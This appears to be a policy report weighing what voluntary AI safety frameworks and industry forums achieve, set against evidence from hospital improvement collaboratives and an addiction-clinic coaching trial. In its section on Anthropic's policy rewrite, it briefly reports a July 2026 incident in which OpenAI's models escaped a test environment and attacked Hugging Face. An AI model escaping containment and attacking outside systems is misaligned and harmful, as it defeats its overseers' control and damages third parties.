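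Anthropic's case is a small test of what law adds to voluntary policy. In December 2025, weeks before the California act took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged this document less comprehensive than Anthropic's existing voluntary policy.

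For most of the later frameworks, nobody outside the companies can separate these causes. Between May 2024 and February 2025, a company such as Microsoft could read its rivals' policies, attend Forum meetings, consult METR and see a government deadline approaching. A single footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to a British government paper, METR's work, the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Forum's technical reports. Dated drafts, or interviews with the people who wrote them, might show which of these influences changed the text.

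### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. They included testing, information sharing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the companies had kept them, using 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

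The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights, and 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results.

Four indicators concern information sharing. All 16 companies belonged to a forum or similar mechanism, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven (43.8%) belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum. Nine (56.3%) shared information with other companies, and two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government.

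The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap is circular, since membership itself earned points for sharing information. But each indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so one or two cannot explain a gap of almost 34 points.

Selection is a more serious problem, because companies large enough to qualify for the Forum also have more staff to test models and write about it. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when evidence collection ended, yet each scored 66.7%, 26 points above the average for non-members. Seven months of meetings probably didn't produce that lead. The researchers also did not score the companies as they were before the commitments, so nobody can tell how much of any score reflects a background trend.

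### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100%, with 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the sections on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

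Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low absolute scores are not surprising, because the researchers deliberately chose a high standard, based on what people might expect from industries with decades of practice.

The researchers combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting provisions that its rivals had already published. The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. For instance, G42 had a formal management committee for AI risk, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero on that criterion. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

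This result is a problem for the platform claim. All the better provisions were on public websites, but companies mostly did not adopt them. Perhaps they had similar unwritten arrangements, or thought their rivals' versions unsuitable. At the least, reading about a good provision did not reliably lead a company to commit to it.

### How far the documents match the practice

Both studies score what companies have published, so a company with strong but secret safeguards will score badly, and one with well-written policies may score higher than its practices merit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reasons not to describe fully how they protect model weights. On the other hand, several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio because they had no models that produce either.

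A company's rank can depend on how its framework is worded. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the SaferAI evaluation, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts practices beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Meta's more explicit commitments. G42 came third in their ranking with 24%, ahead of much larger companies, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework before its staff scored it. They disclosed this and may have scored it fairly, but someone else would have to repeat the scoring before the result could support the claim that outside help works.

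xAI illustrates the gap between promise and conduct. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a public report on a model's abilities and tests), although its framework committed it to share such results. The draft of that framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August.

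After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Outsiders learned of the lapses because Anthropic chose to report them, and comparable self-criticism from other companies is hard to find.

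Frameworks also seem to have changed daily work. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the filters into use in May 2025 and says some other companies have since built similar ones. In September 2026, OpenAI applied its highest cybersecurity threshold to a model, Astra, for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, reaching that threshold meant the model needed stronger safeguards.

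Outsiders cannot tell from a written policy who carries it out. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied the report. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, could have confirmed whether the team had been disbanded.

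### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its best-known commitment. The original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind the models' abilities. Under version 3.0 Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. It moved many of the more demanding safeguards, such as protection against theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

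Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. According to Semafor, an executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The pledge had been weaker than many people believed. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second, from October 2024, broadened the exemption by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a comparable clause within six months, in April 2025, though nobody has shown that it copied Anthropic. The Decoder describes OpenAI's clause as applying when a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable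 protections.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as abandoning earlier commitments. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, was not at Anthropic when the company made those commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they argue that a company has a reason to deny that its model has crossed a threshold if crossing it would be burdensome. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months. But Anthropic still writes these reports itself, and outsiders review them only in limited circumstances.

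The new policy commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the cost is comparable. A forum could supply some of that evidence. However, the cost condition lets Anthropic avoid the most demanding cases, and Anthropic decides whether the condition applies.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. No company appears to have done so publicly, and OpenAI moved towards more caution. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also came as Astra appeared to be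 approaching the highest cybersecurity threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, including OpenAI's, so the pauses may have resulted from that framework. They also followed a public accident that had embarrassed the company, which might have led it to pause even without a framework. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has since called for thresholds that every leading developer would have to meet, so that cautious companies do not lose business. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge.

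## Hospital improvement collaboratives in Michigan and England

Nobody can now separate the causes that led twelve AI companies to publish safety frameworks. Researchers have a better chance of separating causes in hospitals, because there are hundreds of hospitals, many do the same work, and they count infections and deaths. Since the late 1980s some hospitals have joined improvement collaboratives, time-limited programmes in which teams from many organisations meet, share data and work on one problem. Besides contact and information, members get coaching, a target and regular comparisons of their results with other members'.

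### How a collaborative works

One widely used design is the Breakthrough Series of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit. Such a collaborative lasts six to 15 months and brings together 12 to 160 teams, according to *Scaling up Quality Improvement for Surgical Teams (QIST)*, the published plan for a trial in surgery.

The organisers pick one topic where the evidence is good but practice lags behind it. A panel of clinicians and specialists in improvement methods reviews the evidence and draws up a short list of changes. Each hospital then forms a team from several professions and sets itself a measurable target. Typically three members of the team attend the learning sessions, where they hear from the experts and other teams, while the rest work on the changes at the hospital.

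Between sessions the teams test changes on a small scale. Suppose a team wants doctors to cover the patient with a full sterile sheet before inserting a catheter. On Monday one doctor tries it with one patient and finds that the sheets are in a storeroom two floors down. On Tuesday the team puts a few sheets in a cart by the bed and tries again with three patients. Improvement specialists call each round a Plan-Do-Study-Act cycle. The cycles make a practice easier to try out, which Rogers thought would speed its adoption, and let the team adapt it to its own ward. Coaches help the team, which keeps sending in its figures and sees how they compare with the other hospitals' figures.

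Collaboratives combine several methods, so it is hard to use them to test the platform, facilitator and enforcement claims separately. A platform can offer the example of colleagues, but coaching is closer to a facilitator's work, and regular comparison puts some pressure on the lowest performers, even if nobody can fine them. Any of these may explain a collaborative's success. Researchers did separate some of these methods in a trial in addiction clinics.

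### What the reviews found

Reviews of improvement collaboratives have mostly reported good results, but from weak evidence. Schouten and colleagues (2008) found only nine controlled studies, with moderate results. *Are quality improvement collaboratives effective?* (Wells, Tamir and Gray, 2018) covered 64 studies. Ten were cluster randomised trials, 24 compared participants with non-participants before and after the programme, and 30 tracked a measure over time. At least one main measure improved in 53 of the 64 studies (83%), and 73% met a stricter rule that required statistically significant differences in at least half of the main measures.

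Improvement on "at least one" measure is a generous test. Suppose that a programme does nothing, and that a study has five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23,

so nearly a quarter of useless programmes would pass. The stricter rule is harder to pass by luck, but it can't correct for studies that nobody published. NIHR, the British health research funder, noted in its summary that a tendency to report positive findings had probably biased the results. Fewer than a third of the studies met specific criteria for their design. All eight studies that went on collecting data for at least six months found that the improvements had lasted. This is encouraging, although hospitals that keep counting after a programme ends may also be the ones that care most about the problem.

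Zamboni, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?*, object that such counts ignore the size of the improvements. They add that most studies rely on figures the clinics reported themselves, and that studies usually draw conclusions only from clinics that completed the programme. Averages from those studies therefore exclude clinics that dropped out because the changes proved impossible.

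The review they consider the most robust estimated that collaboratives alone had a median effect on patients' health of less than two percentage points. When collaboratives were combined with training, the estimated effects were 52 to 63 points on what health workers did and 111.6 points on patients' health. A simple percentage can't change by more than 100 points, so at least the last figure should be treated with caution. Even so, the contrast suggests that meetings and test cycles achieve little where staff don't yet know how to do the work. Engineers at a frontier AI developer are more likely to have that knowledge already.

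Zamboni and colleagues also looked for the conditions under which collaboratives succeed. They included 32 studies, only nine of them from low- or middle-income countries. Success seemed to be associated with suitable outside support, functioning local teams, good leadership, and a topic that fitted national priorities, but they rated the evidence for all of these as weak. Taking part may improve knowledge, problem-solving and teamwork within a hospital, and contact between hospitals may add recognition from peers and a sense of what counts as normal. The review left open whether a hospital needs a certain capacity before it joins, which is close to Cohen and Levinthal's point that a firm must already know something to learn more.

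In *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?* (2023), McGowan, Martin and colleagues studied a long-running group of collaboratives in Michigan that had shown sustained improvements, but they still described the general evidence on collaboratives as mixed.

### The Keystone project in Michigan

The best-known collaborative also took place in Michigan. The state's hospital association and researchers at Johns Hopkins University used federal money to set up the Keystone project, mainly to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines in intensive care. A central line is a narrow tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart, to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood with them.

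The project promoted five practices: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers during the insertion, preferring the vein under the collarbone, and removing any line the patient no longer needs. The checklist of these steps came with a great deal of organised help. For that reason, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, describe as a myth the popular account that credits the results to the checklist.

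To join Keystone, a hospital had to send a letter of commitment from its chief executive. Each intensive care unit named a project leader, typically a nurse manager, who could spend about 10% of their time on the work. The team also had to include a doctor, a data coordinator and a hospital executive. These promises were not legally binding, but if all 103 units kept them, the leaders' hours alone equaled about ten full-time posts. Because the hospitals supplied this time, we can't infer from Keystone's success what a forum achieves when its members assign nobody to the work.

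The units began with at least six weeks of weekly coaching calls, which drew hundreds of callers. After five months, their teams met for a two-day residential workshop and then started the infection-prevention practices. Calls continued monthly and workshops every six months until the program ended, and units could consult the experts between calls. The coaches explained how to measure infections, overcome common obstacles, and deal with colleagues who refused to cooperate.

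The project's leaders asked each unit to stock a cart with everything needed to insert a line, so that nobody would skip a step because an item was missing. A nurse watched the doctor insert the line, recorded whether the doctor followed the checklist, and was supposed to step in if the doctor didn't. This was a large change, because nurses seldom supervise doctors. Some doctors complained that it might make them look stupid in front of colleagues, and some nurses were afraid of having their "heads bitten off".

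Every month the intensive care units sent in their infection counts, and each could compare itself with anonymous figures for the whole group. The project's leaders asked for the counts to come from infection control staff who did not work for the units.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported that the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter in place for one day) to 2.3 after three months and 1.4 after 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were then reporting no infections. Rates stayed low for another 18 months of follow-up.

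The study had no control group and compared the units only with their own past. Central line infections were already becoming rarer, and a later analysis of 20 years of data found that rates fell steeply from 1990. That long-term trend could hardly explain a 70% fall in the mean within three months, but a change in how units counted infections could explain at least part of it, because the hospitals reported their own figures.

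Two later studies make it more likely that the effect was real. One compared 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region and found that deaths in hospital had fallen in the Keystone group relative to the others, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The other was a cluster randomised trial in hospitals outside the original project, in which those that used the programme reduced their infections faster than the background trend. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) concludes from these studies that Keystone's effects were "probably real". It is still unknown how much of the original fall was due to the project.

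### What may have made Keystone work

*Explaining Michigan* offers six reasons for the success, several of which concern relations between the units. Only 40 units signed up after the first invitation, which appeared in the hospital association's newsletter. Others asked to join as word spread, until the project covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Staying out had probably become embarrassing. Greenhalgh and colleagues had likewise found that organisations watch what comparable ones do.

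After joining, the units became a community, which gave members who valued one another's respect a reason to keep up. As many as 500 people came to the workshops, where the organisers added a cocktail hour and handed out T-shirts listing every participating hospital. Teams gradually took over most of the agenda, described their problems openly, and talked between meetings.

The project also persuaded doctors that the infections could be prevented. Many had regarded them as an unavoidable part of intensive care. At the workshops they heard about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also saw that some units had far lower rates than others, which made it hard to argue that nothing could be done.

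The leaders insisted on the core practices but let each unit write its own checklist. This resembles the distinction Greenhalgh and colleagues drew between the hard core of a practice and its soft periphery. Keystone's plan had also called for Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles, which many descriptions treat as central to the textbook model, but its leaders did not promote them.

The project also used some compulsion, which the paper calls "hard edges". If a unit failed to return its data, the project's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still didn't arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. The leaders also told nurses to phone them if a doctor insisted on an unsafe insertion. No nurse called for this reason, but some said that threatening to call worked very well. The Frontier Model Forum describes no comparable consequence for a company that doesn't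 act on a warning.

These explanations were plausible, but nobody had tested them. Two of the five researchers who proposed them had led the project. The other three were social scientists who interpreted its documents and the leaders' memories after it had succeeded, and no outside observer had watched the units at work. A similar project might have used T-shirts, moving stories and stern phone calls and still failed. A project in England soon provided a partial test of the explanations.

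### Matching Michigan

In April 2009 England's National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, launched a two-year programme to bring infections down to Keystone's level. The chief executives of all 139 acute hospitals with intensive care units agreed to take part. Of the hospitals' 223 units, 215 submitted at least some data, and 196 of those were adult units. Keystone's scientific leaders advised the programme and gave it their materials.

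The units joined in four groups at different times, a stepped design in which units still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. The organisers formed the groups mainly by region and readiness rather than at random, so the comparison is weaker than in a randomised trial, though much better than none. If the programme reduced infections and little else did, the waiting groups should have stayed near the original rate until they joined.

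The mean infection rate in adult units fell 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last, close to Keystone's 1.4. Researchers who compared only the first and last quarters would have judged the programme a success.

The groups that waited, however, improved just as quickly. Each new group of adult units started at about the infection rate the previous group had reached after its training. The training day on the five practices and the accompanying changes to ward culture did not speed up the decline. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. Units that attended both training days submitted more complete data but did not have lower infection rates.

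All this suggests a strong background trend, though it doesn't prove the programme had no effect. The waiting units could read about the methods on a public website, and some may have hurried to improve before their turn. If so, the comparison understates what the programme achieved. Keystone's published success may also have influenced English units long before 2009.

The practices had reached England by several other routes. The Department of Health had issued two sets of instructions on central lines in 2007. A 2006 law gave inspectors new powers over infection control, and in 2009 some hospitals had to show that they complied to receive a percentage of their income. Professional opinion was shifting at the same time. The English figures are therefore compatible with the enforcement claim, but nobody can say how much of the decline was due to inspections and financial incentives and how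 much to doctors learning from one another.

### Why the English units responded so differently

For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 members of staff. They sorted the 17 by how far staff credited the programme for the way they worked. One unit had transformed its practice, five had used the programme to boost efforts already under way, and staff in the other 11 attributed little or nothing to it.

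These groups reflect what staff believed, not measured infection rates, which the researchers could not verify. Units may also have changed after the researchers visited. One of the four researchers had advised the programme as its senior clinical lead, which might have made him judge it more kindly, but the conclusions are not very favourable.

The English programme copied most of Keystone's components but not how they fitted together. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Dixon-Woods and colleagues.

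| Feature | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Who led it | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Start | Six weeks of weekly coaching calls | Training in data collection |
| Meetings | All units together, every six months, usually overnight | Two training events per group, of a day or less |
| Later contact | Regular calls with 100 to 200 participants | Calls stopped after poor attendance; online seminars drew few people |
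| Who counted infections | Infection control staff from outside the unit | Each unit chose its own method |
| The five practices | New to the units as a checklist | Largely government policy since 2007 |
| First mean rate in adult units | 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days |

**Peer community.** English participants valued hearing from colleagues at the training events, but units did not meet again afterwards. Most staff had little chance to learn how other units worked, so they assumed their own unit's practices were normal. The programme also had only two nurses who could visit hospitals to give advice, about one for every 110 units, which was far too few. Few units can have had much of a facilitator's time, so the programme is a poor test of the facilitator claim.

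Staff in the transformed unit had thought their infection rate was acceptable, and they were shocked into action when they saw the figures. But some other units dismissed a high rate as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that nothing needed to change, although they hadn't always counted infections carefully enough to know the rate was low.

Outside reviewers checked 17 hospital units and agreed with the local staff on 94% of the patients whose blood tests had found bacteria, so units mostly judged their cases correctly. But the number of blood tests varied from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days, and a unit that tests an eighth as often as another will miss infections that the other records. Incident counts at AI developers can mislead in the same way if some developers look for incidents less often than others.

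Many staff had experienced earlier infection campaigns as harsh, and saw Matching Michigan as another order from above. Some suspected that the agency would use their figures to judge or shame them, despite assurances that it wanted them only for learning. Others were offended, and in one unit somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Some consultants also disputed the advice to wear a hat and mask during insertions, almost the only new clinical instruction, because they thought it lacked evidence.

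Yet central authority also helped leaders in the boosted units, who used the programme to ask for resources and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. One senior nurse called the programme "merely a hook" for changes her team already wanted. Outside pressure thus worked best where someone in the unit was ready to use it, which fits Greenhalgh and colleagues' finding that mandates raise motivation but not capacity.

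Having that person inside the unit may have mattered more than any part of the programme. In the transformed unit, a young consultant and his colleagues had nurses watch them insert lines too, to show junior doctors that the same rules applied to everybody. He chose senior nurses as the first observers because they would be confident enough to interrupt. In units with little change, even the staff running the programme sometimes doubted that it was necessary. Eleven of the safety teams struggled to involve an executive, and one team met only by email.

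Many units adopted the clinical practices without fully adopting the programme. Staff in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme, knew the recommended practices and widely used them. Hygiene during insertions was mostly very good. But only eight of the 17 participating units understood that they should go through the checklist during the insertion, not afterwards, and only two did so consistently. Few units made the wider changes to ward culture, with three distributing the safety survey and three displaying their infection rates to staff.

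Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that joining a programme is only one of many ways units can reach the same good practice, though they still think the methods work where a unit carries them out. On this view, the English programme shows how little a collaborative can add once most members have made the easy gains, and how much of its effect is lost if members rarely meet. Both conditions were present in the same programme, so its results can't show which did more to limit its effect.

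One lasting result was a new national collaboration in 2011 to count bloodstream infections in a standard way. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, it arose because units varied widely in how they detected and reported infections.

### When practice changes but deaths do not

Assigning hospitals at random is the best way to separate a programme's effect from a background trend. Horbar and colleagues did this in 2004 within the Vermont Oxford Network, whose member hospitals pool data on premature and very small babies. Some neonatal intensive care units received a collaborative programme with feedback on their own results, a workshop and continuing advice from experts, while others carried on as usual. The programme encouraged units in the first group to give surfactant, which helps premature babies' lungs stay open, sooner after birth.

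The collaborative units gave the treatment sooner, but the trial found no significant difference in deaths. The comparison units also belonged to the network, so something in the extra programme, rather than membership, made staff act faster. This counts against the view that membership of a platform is enough. The trial doesn't show whether the feedback, the workshop or the advice made the difference.

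There are several possible reasons why deaths did not follow. Earlier treatment may help less than doctors hoped, or the units may have changed too little. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme lowers deaths from 15% to 14% and that each group has 3,000 babies. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone tends to move it, is

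√(0.15 × 0.85 / 3,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 3,000) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points. A real gain of one point would then usually be indistinguishable from luck. The uncertainty is even greater in a cluster randomised trial.

Other collaboratives have had similar results. Zamboni and colleagues report that a British trial of a collaborative to reduce deaths after abdominal surgery found no evidence of better survival. In another neonatal collaborative, infections and surgical interventions became less common but mortality did not change significantly.

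A study of AI developers would face a severe version of this problem. Researchers might be able to count how many companies review their training incidents, but the disasters those reviews are meant to prevent are hopefully far too rare to compare. They would have to measure whether companies follow a practice and rely on other evidence that it prevents harm. Keystone could rely on earlier research that linked its five practices to fewer infections. Few AI safety practices have comparable support, so a forum could spread one that turns out to be of little use.

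### What collaboratives cost

A collaborative needs people to recruit the hospitals, run the meetings and write the materials, and money to pay for travel. The largest and least visible cost may be the hours that clinical staff spend away from patients. In *Costs and economic evaluations of Quality Improvement Collaboratives in healthcare*, de la Perrelle, Radisic and colleagues (2020) searched for studies of these costs and found only eight. They classed the results of five as favourable, two as unclear and one as unfavourable.

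A Dutch diabetes collaborative was among the cheapest, at about $19 per patient, in 2018 dollars, and between $1,550 and $1,714 for each additional year of life in full health. A different diabetes programme also improved care, but in most scenarios its evaluators considered, an extra healthy year cost more than $100,000, their usual limit for good value. A collaborative on pressure ulcers in long-term care also exceeded its €80,000 limit in most scenarios. The unfavourable study found no link between hospitals' general spending on quality improvement and savings or better health.

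The favourable results probably make the method look better than it is because, as the reviewers acknowledge, programmes that lost money may never have been published. However, the five favourable studies counted only savings to the health system. Including other benefits, such as patients' working time, would have improved the balance.

The comparison is also different for an AI developer. A hospital that prevents an infection saves the cost of treating it, so a collaborative can pay for itself within the same budget. A developer that pauses a training run to review an incident pays for the idle chips, while much of the benefit may go to people outside the company. Low-cost help would therefore matter more to developers, but most of these studies give only the cost of the whole collaborative. The trial in addiction clinics did compare the costs of its parts.

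## A trial that separated phone calls, meetings and coaching

David Gustafson of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and his colleagues ran a cluster randomised trial, NIATx 200, to find out which part of a collaborative is effective. They randomly assigned 201 addiction treatment clinics in five American states to join monthly group phone calls, send staff to meetings, work with a coach, or do all three. The trial comes close to a direct test of the platform claim against the facilitator claim.

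The trial's published plan, *Disseminating quality improvement* (Quanbeck, Gustafson and colleagues, 2011), reports that more than half of the people who made a first appointment at addiction treatment clinics never came, and that long waits were one reason. An earlier collaborative of 39 agencies had cut waiting times with the full set of calls, meetings and coaching. But those agencies were a select group and the full set was expensive, according to the trial's registry entry, *Evaluating Improvement Strategies in Addiction Treatment (NIATx 200)* (University of Wisconsin, Madison). The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary clinics could get the same benefit from only part of the set.

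### What each clinic received

Support lasted 18 months, starting in October 2007 in three states and February 2008 in the other two. Clinics spent six months on reducing waiting time, six on keeping patients in treatment, and six on attracting new ones. The researchers randomised clinics within each state and balanced the groups by clinic size and quality of management. They put clinics run by the same organisation in the same group, so that methods wouldn't spread between groups.

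The table combines the protocol with two companion papers. *Adaptation of the Grasha Riechman Student Learning Style Survey* describes how the coaches taught, and *Influence of participation in a quality improvement collaborative on staff perceptions* gives the size of each group.

| Group | What a clinic got | Who led it | Clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | A monthly phone conference with other clinics | One or two coaches | 49 |
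| Learning sessions | Three face-to-face conferences, each lasting several days | Three coaches | 54 |
| Coaching | A one-day visit, a one-hour call every month, and email | A coach assigned to the clinic | 50 |
| Combination | All of the above | All of the above | 48 |

Every clinic could also use a website with step-by-step instructions, measuring tools, case studies, and a place to ask experts questions and talk to other clinics. All four groups therefore had a platform, but they differed in the help that came with it.

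The coaches only just count as facilitators, since each visited a clinic once and did the rest remotely. Most coaches on NIATx programmes have worked as clinicians or administrators and have led similar changes in their own organisations, according to *Opening the “black box” of organizational coaching for implementation*, so a clinic's coach was something like a peer who was paid to help. Coaches also put clinics in touch with others that had solved the same problem, so coaching in this trial included some peer learning.

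### How a coach might help a clinic drop appointments

Quanbeck and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic's experience with coaching, which shows what they expected a coach to do.

Staff start with a "walk-through", going through admission as a patient would, and discover how long people wait. The coach visits, explains ways to shorten the wait, and has the team pick one. They choose to drop appointments and invite callers to walk in the next morning, an idea from a case study on the website. The coach goes through the case study with them in detail, including how the other clinic trained its staff, and helps them work out how to measure waiting times before they change anything.

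The team tests the change in small cycles, like those of the hospital collaboratives. It first offers walk-ins to three callers. One of them has to work, so the team adds times at the end of the day and tries again with five callers. Within about three weeks it offers walk-ins to everyone who calls.

The idea came from the website, which clinics in all four groups could read. The coach helped the team choose it, adapt it and measure the results. The team's leader was also the clinic's medical director and could order the change himself. A coach who spoke only to company B's head of safety, who can't order such a change, might achieve much less.

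### What happened to waiting times, new patients and retention

Waiting time was the average number of days between a patient's first contact and first treatment. It fell significantly in the three groups that had meetings, coaching or both, but not in the group that had only calls. The number of new patients rose significantly only in the two groups with coaches. Retention, the share of patients who stayed from the first to the fourth treatment session, did not improve significantly in any group.

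The ranges in the next table are rough. They come from working backwards from the trial's P values, which measure how easily chance could produce a result that large. For coaching, the P value of 0.001 corresponds to an estimate about 3.29 standard errors away from zero, so one standard error is 4.6 / 3.29 ≈ 1.4 days, and the 95% range is

4.6 ± 1.96 × 1.4, or about 1.9 to 7.3 days.

| Group | Fall in waiting time (days) | Rise in new patients | Retention |
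|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Learning sessions | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.2) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Coaching | 4.6 (1.9 to 7.3) | 19.5% (2% to 37%) | Not significant |
| Combination | 4.7 (1.9 to 7.5) | 8.9% (1% to 17%) | Not significant |

The ranges overlap a lot. Coaching beat meetings by 1.1 days on waiting times, but the standard error of that difference is about two days, so meetings could easily have been as good. The researchers designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.2 days, so it was unlikely to detect a difference of one day. It may also have missed a small benefit from the calls.

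Coaching's lead over the combination in new patients could also be due to chance. The researchers tested three outcomes in four groups, which amounts to 12 tests, and a common correction for multiple tests would require a P value below 0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.004. Only the falls in waiting time in the two coached groups meet that threshold. The P values were 0.028 and 0.029 for the results on new patients and 0.012 for waiting time after learning sessions.

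The case for coaching over calls is stronger. *NIATx200* (2011), a conference abstract, compared the groups directly and reported that the coaching and combination groups improved significantly more than the calls group. Without that comparison, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another wouldn't show that the two groups differ. The abstract lists significant falls in waiting time only for the coaching and combination groups, not for learning sessions, which is another reason to be cautious about the benefit of meetings.

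Adding calls and meetings to coaching seems to have made almost no difference on average. If coaching and learning sessions had each contributed something separate, clinics with both should have cut their waits by around eight days (4.6 + 3.5), but they cut them by 4.7. Perhaps a clinic needs only one strong source of encouragement to reorganise its appointments, and it doesn't much matter which. Or perhaps most clinics could cut their waits by only about five days. Quanbeck and colleagues had also worried beforehand that the full package might give clinics inconsistent advice or put so much pressure on staff that they lost their own motivation.

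The combination may have had one advantage over coaching alone. According to the conference abstract, its clinics varied less in how much they improved. Coaching alone would still be the choice for raising the average, but if a single careless AI developer could cause a disaster, a government might pay more for a programme in which fewer members improve too little.

### The price of a day

Coaching cost an estimated $2,878 per clinic and the combination $7,930. Dividing by the days saved gives

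$2,878 / 4.6 ≈ $626 per day of waiting time under coaching, and

$7,930 / 4.7 ≈ $1,687 per day under the combination.

Each day gained therefore cost a little over a third as much with coaching as with the combination. The combination cost $5,052 more than coaching and gained only an extra tenth of a day, which works out at about $50,000 for a full day. That figure is very uncertain, because a tenth of a day is far smaller than the trial could measure. If the combination's true advantage were two days, which the data allow, the additional cost would be about $2,500 per day.

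These ratios count only what a state authority would spend to organise each programme, such as coaches' pay, hotels, travel and data management. They leave out the clinics' own costs, which the researchers had no budget to measure. Three people from each clinic were supposed to take part, so three conferences would take up 18 working days of their combined time if each lasted two days. The coach's visit and 18 one-hour calls would take up about ten. Clinics in the combination group needed time for both, plus the group calls, so including the clinics' costs would probably favour coaching even more.

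Both ratios also include the whole fall in waiting time, even any part that was due to a background trend rather than the programme. A day saved at a clinic with 60 patients a year counts the same as a day saved at one with 1,000. Neither ratio includes the benefit of treating new patients, which may have mattered more than a shorter wait for many clinics, and certainly for the patients.

A frontier AI developer can easily afford a few thousand dollars. The larger drawbacks of a coach would be the demands on engineers' time and the risk of letting an outsider see how the developer trains its models. The trial involved no comparable risk.

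### Why the calls achieved so little

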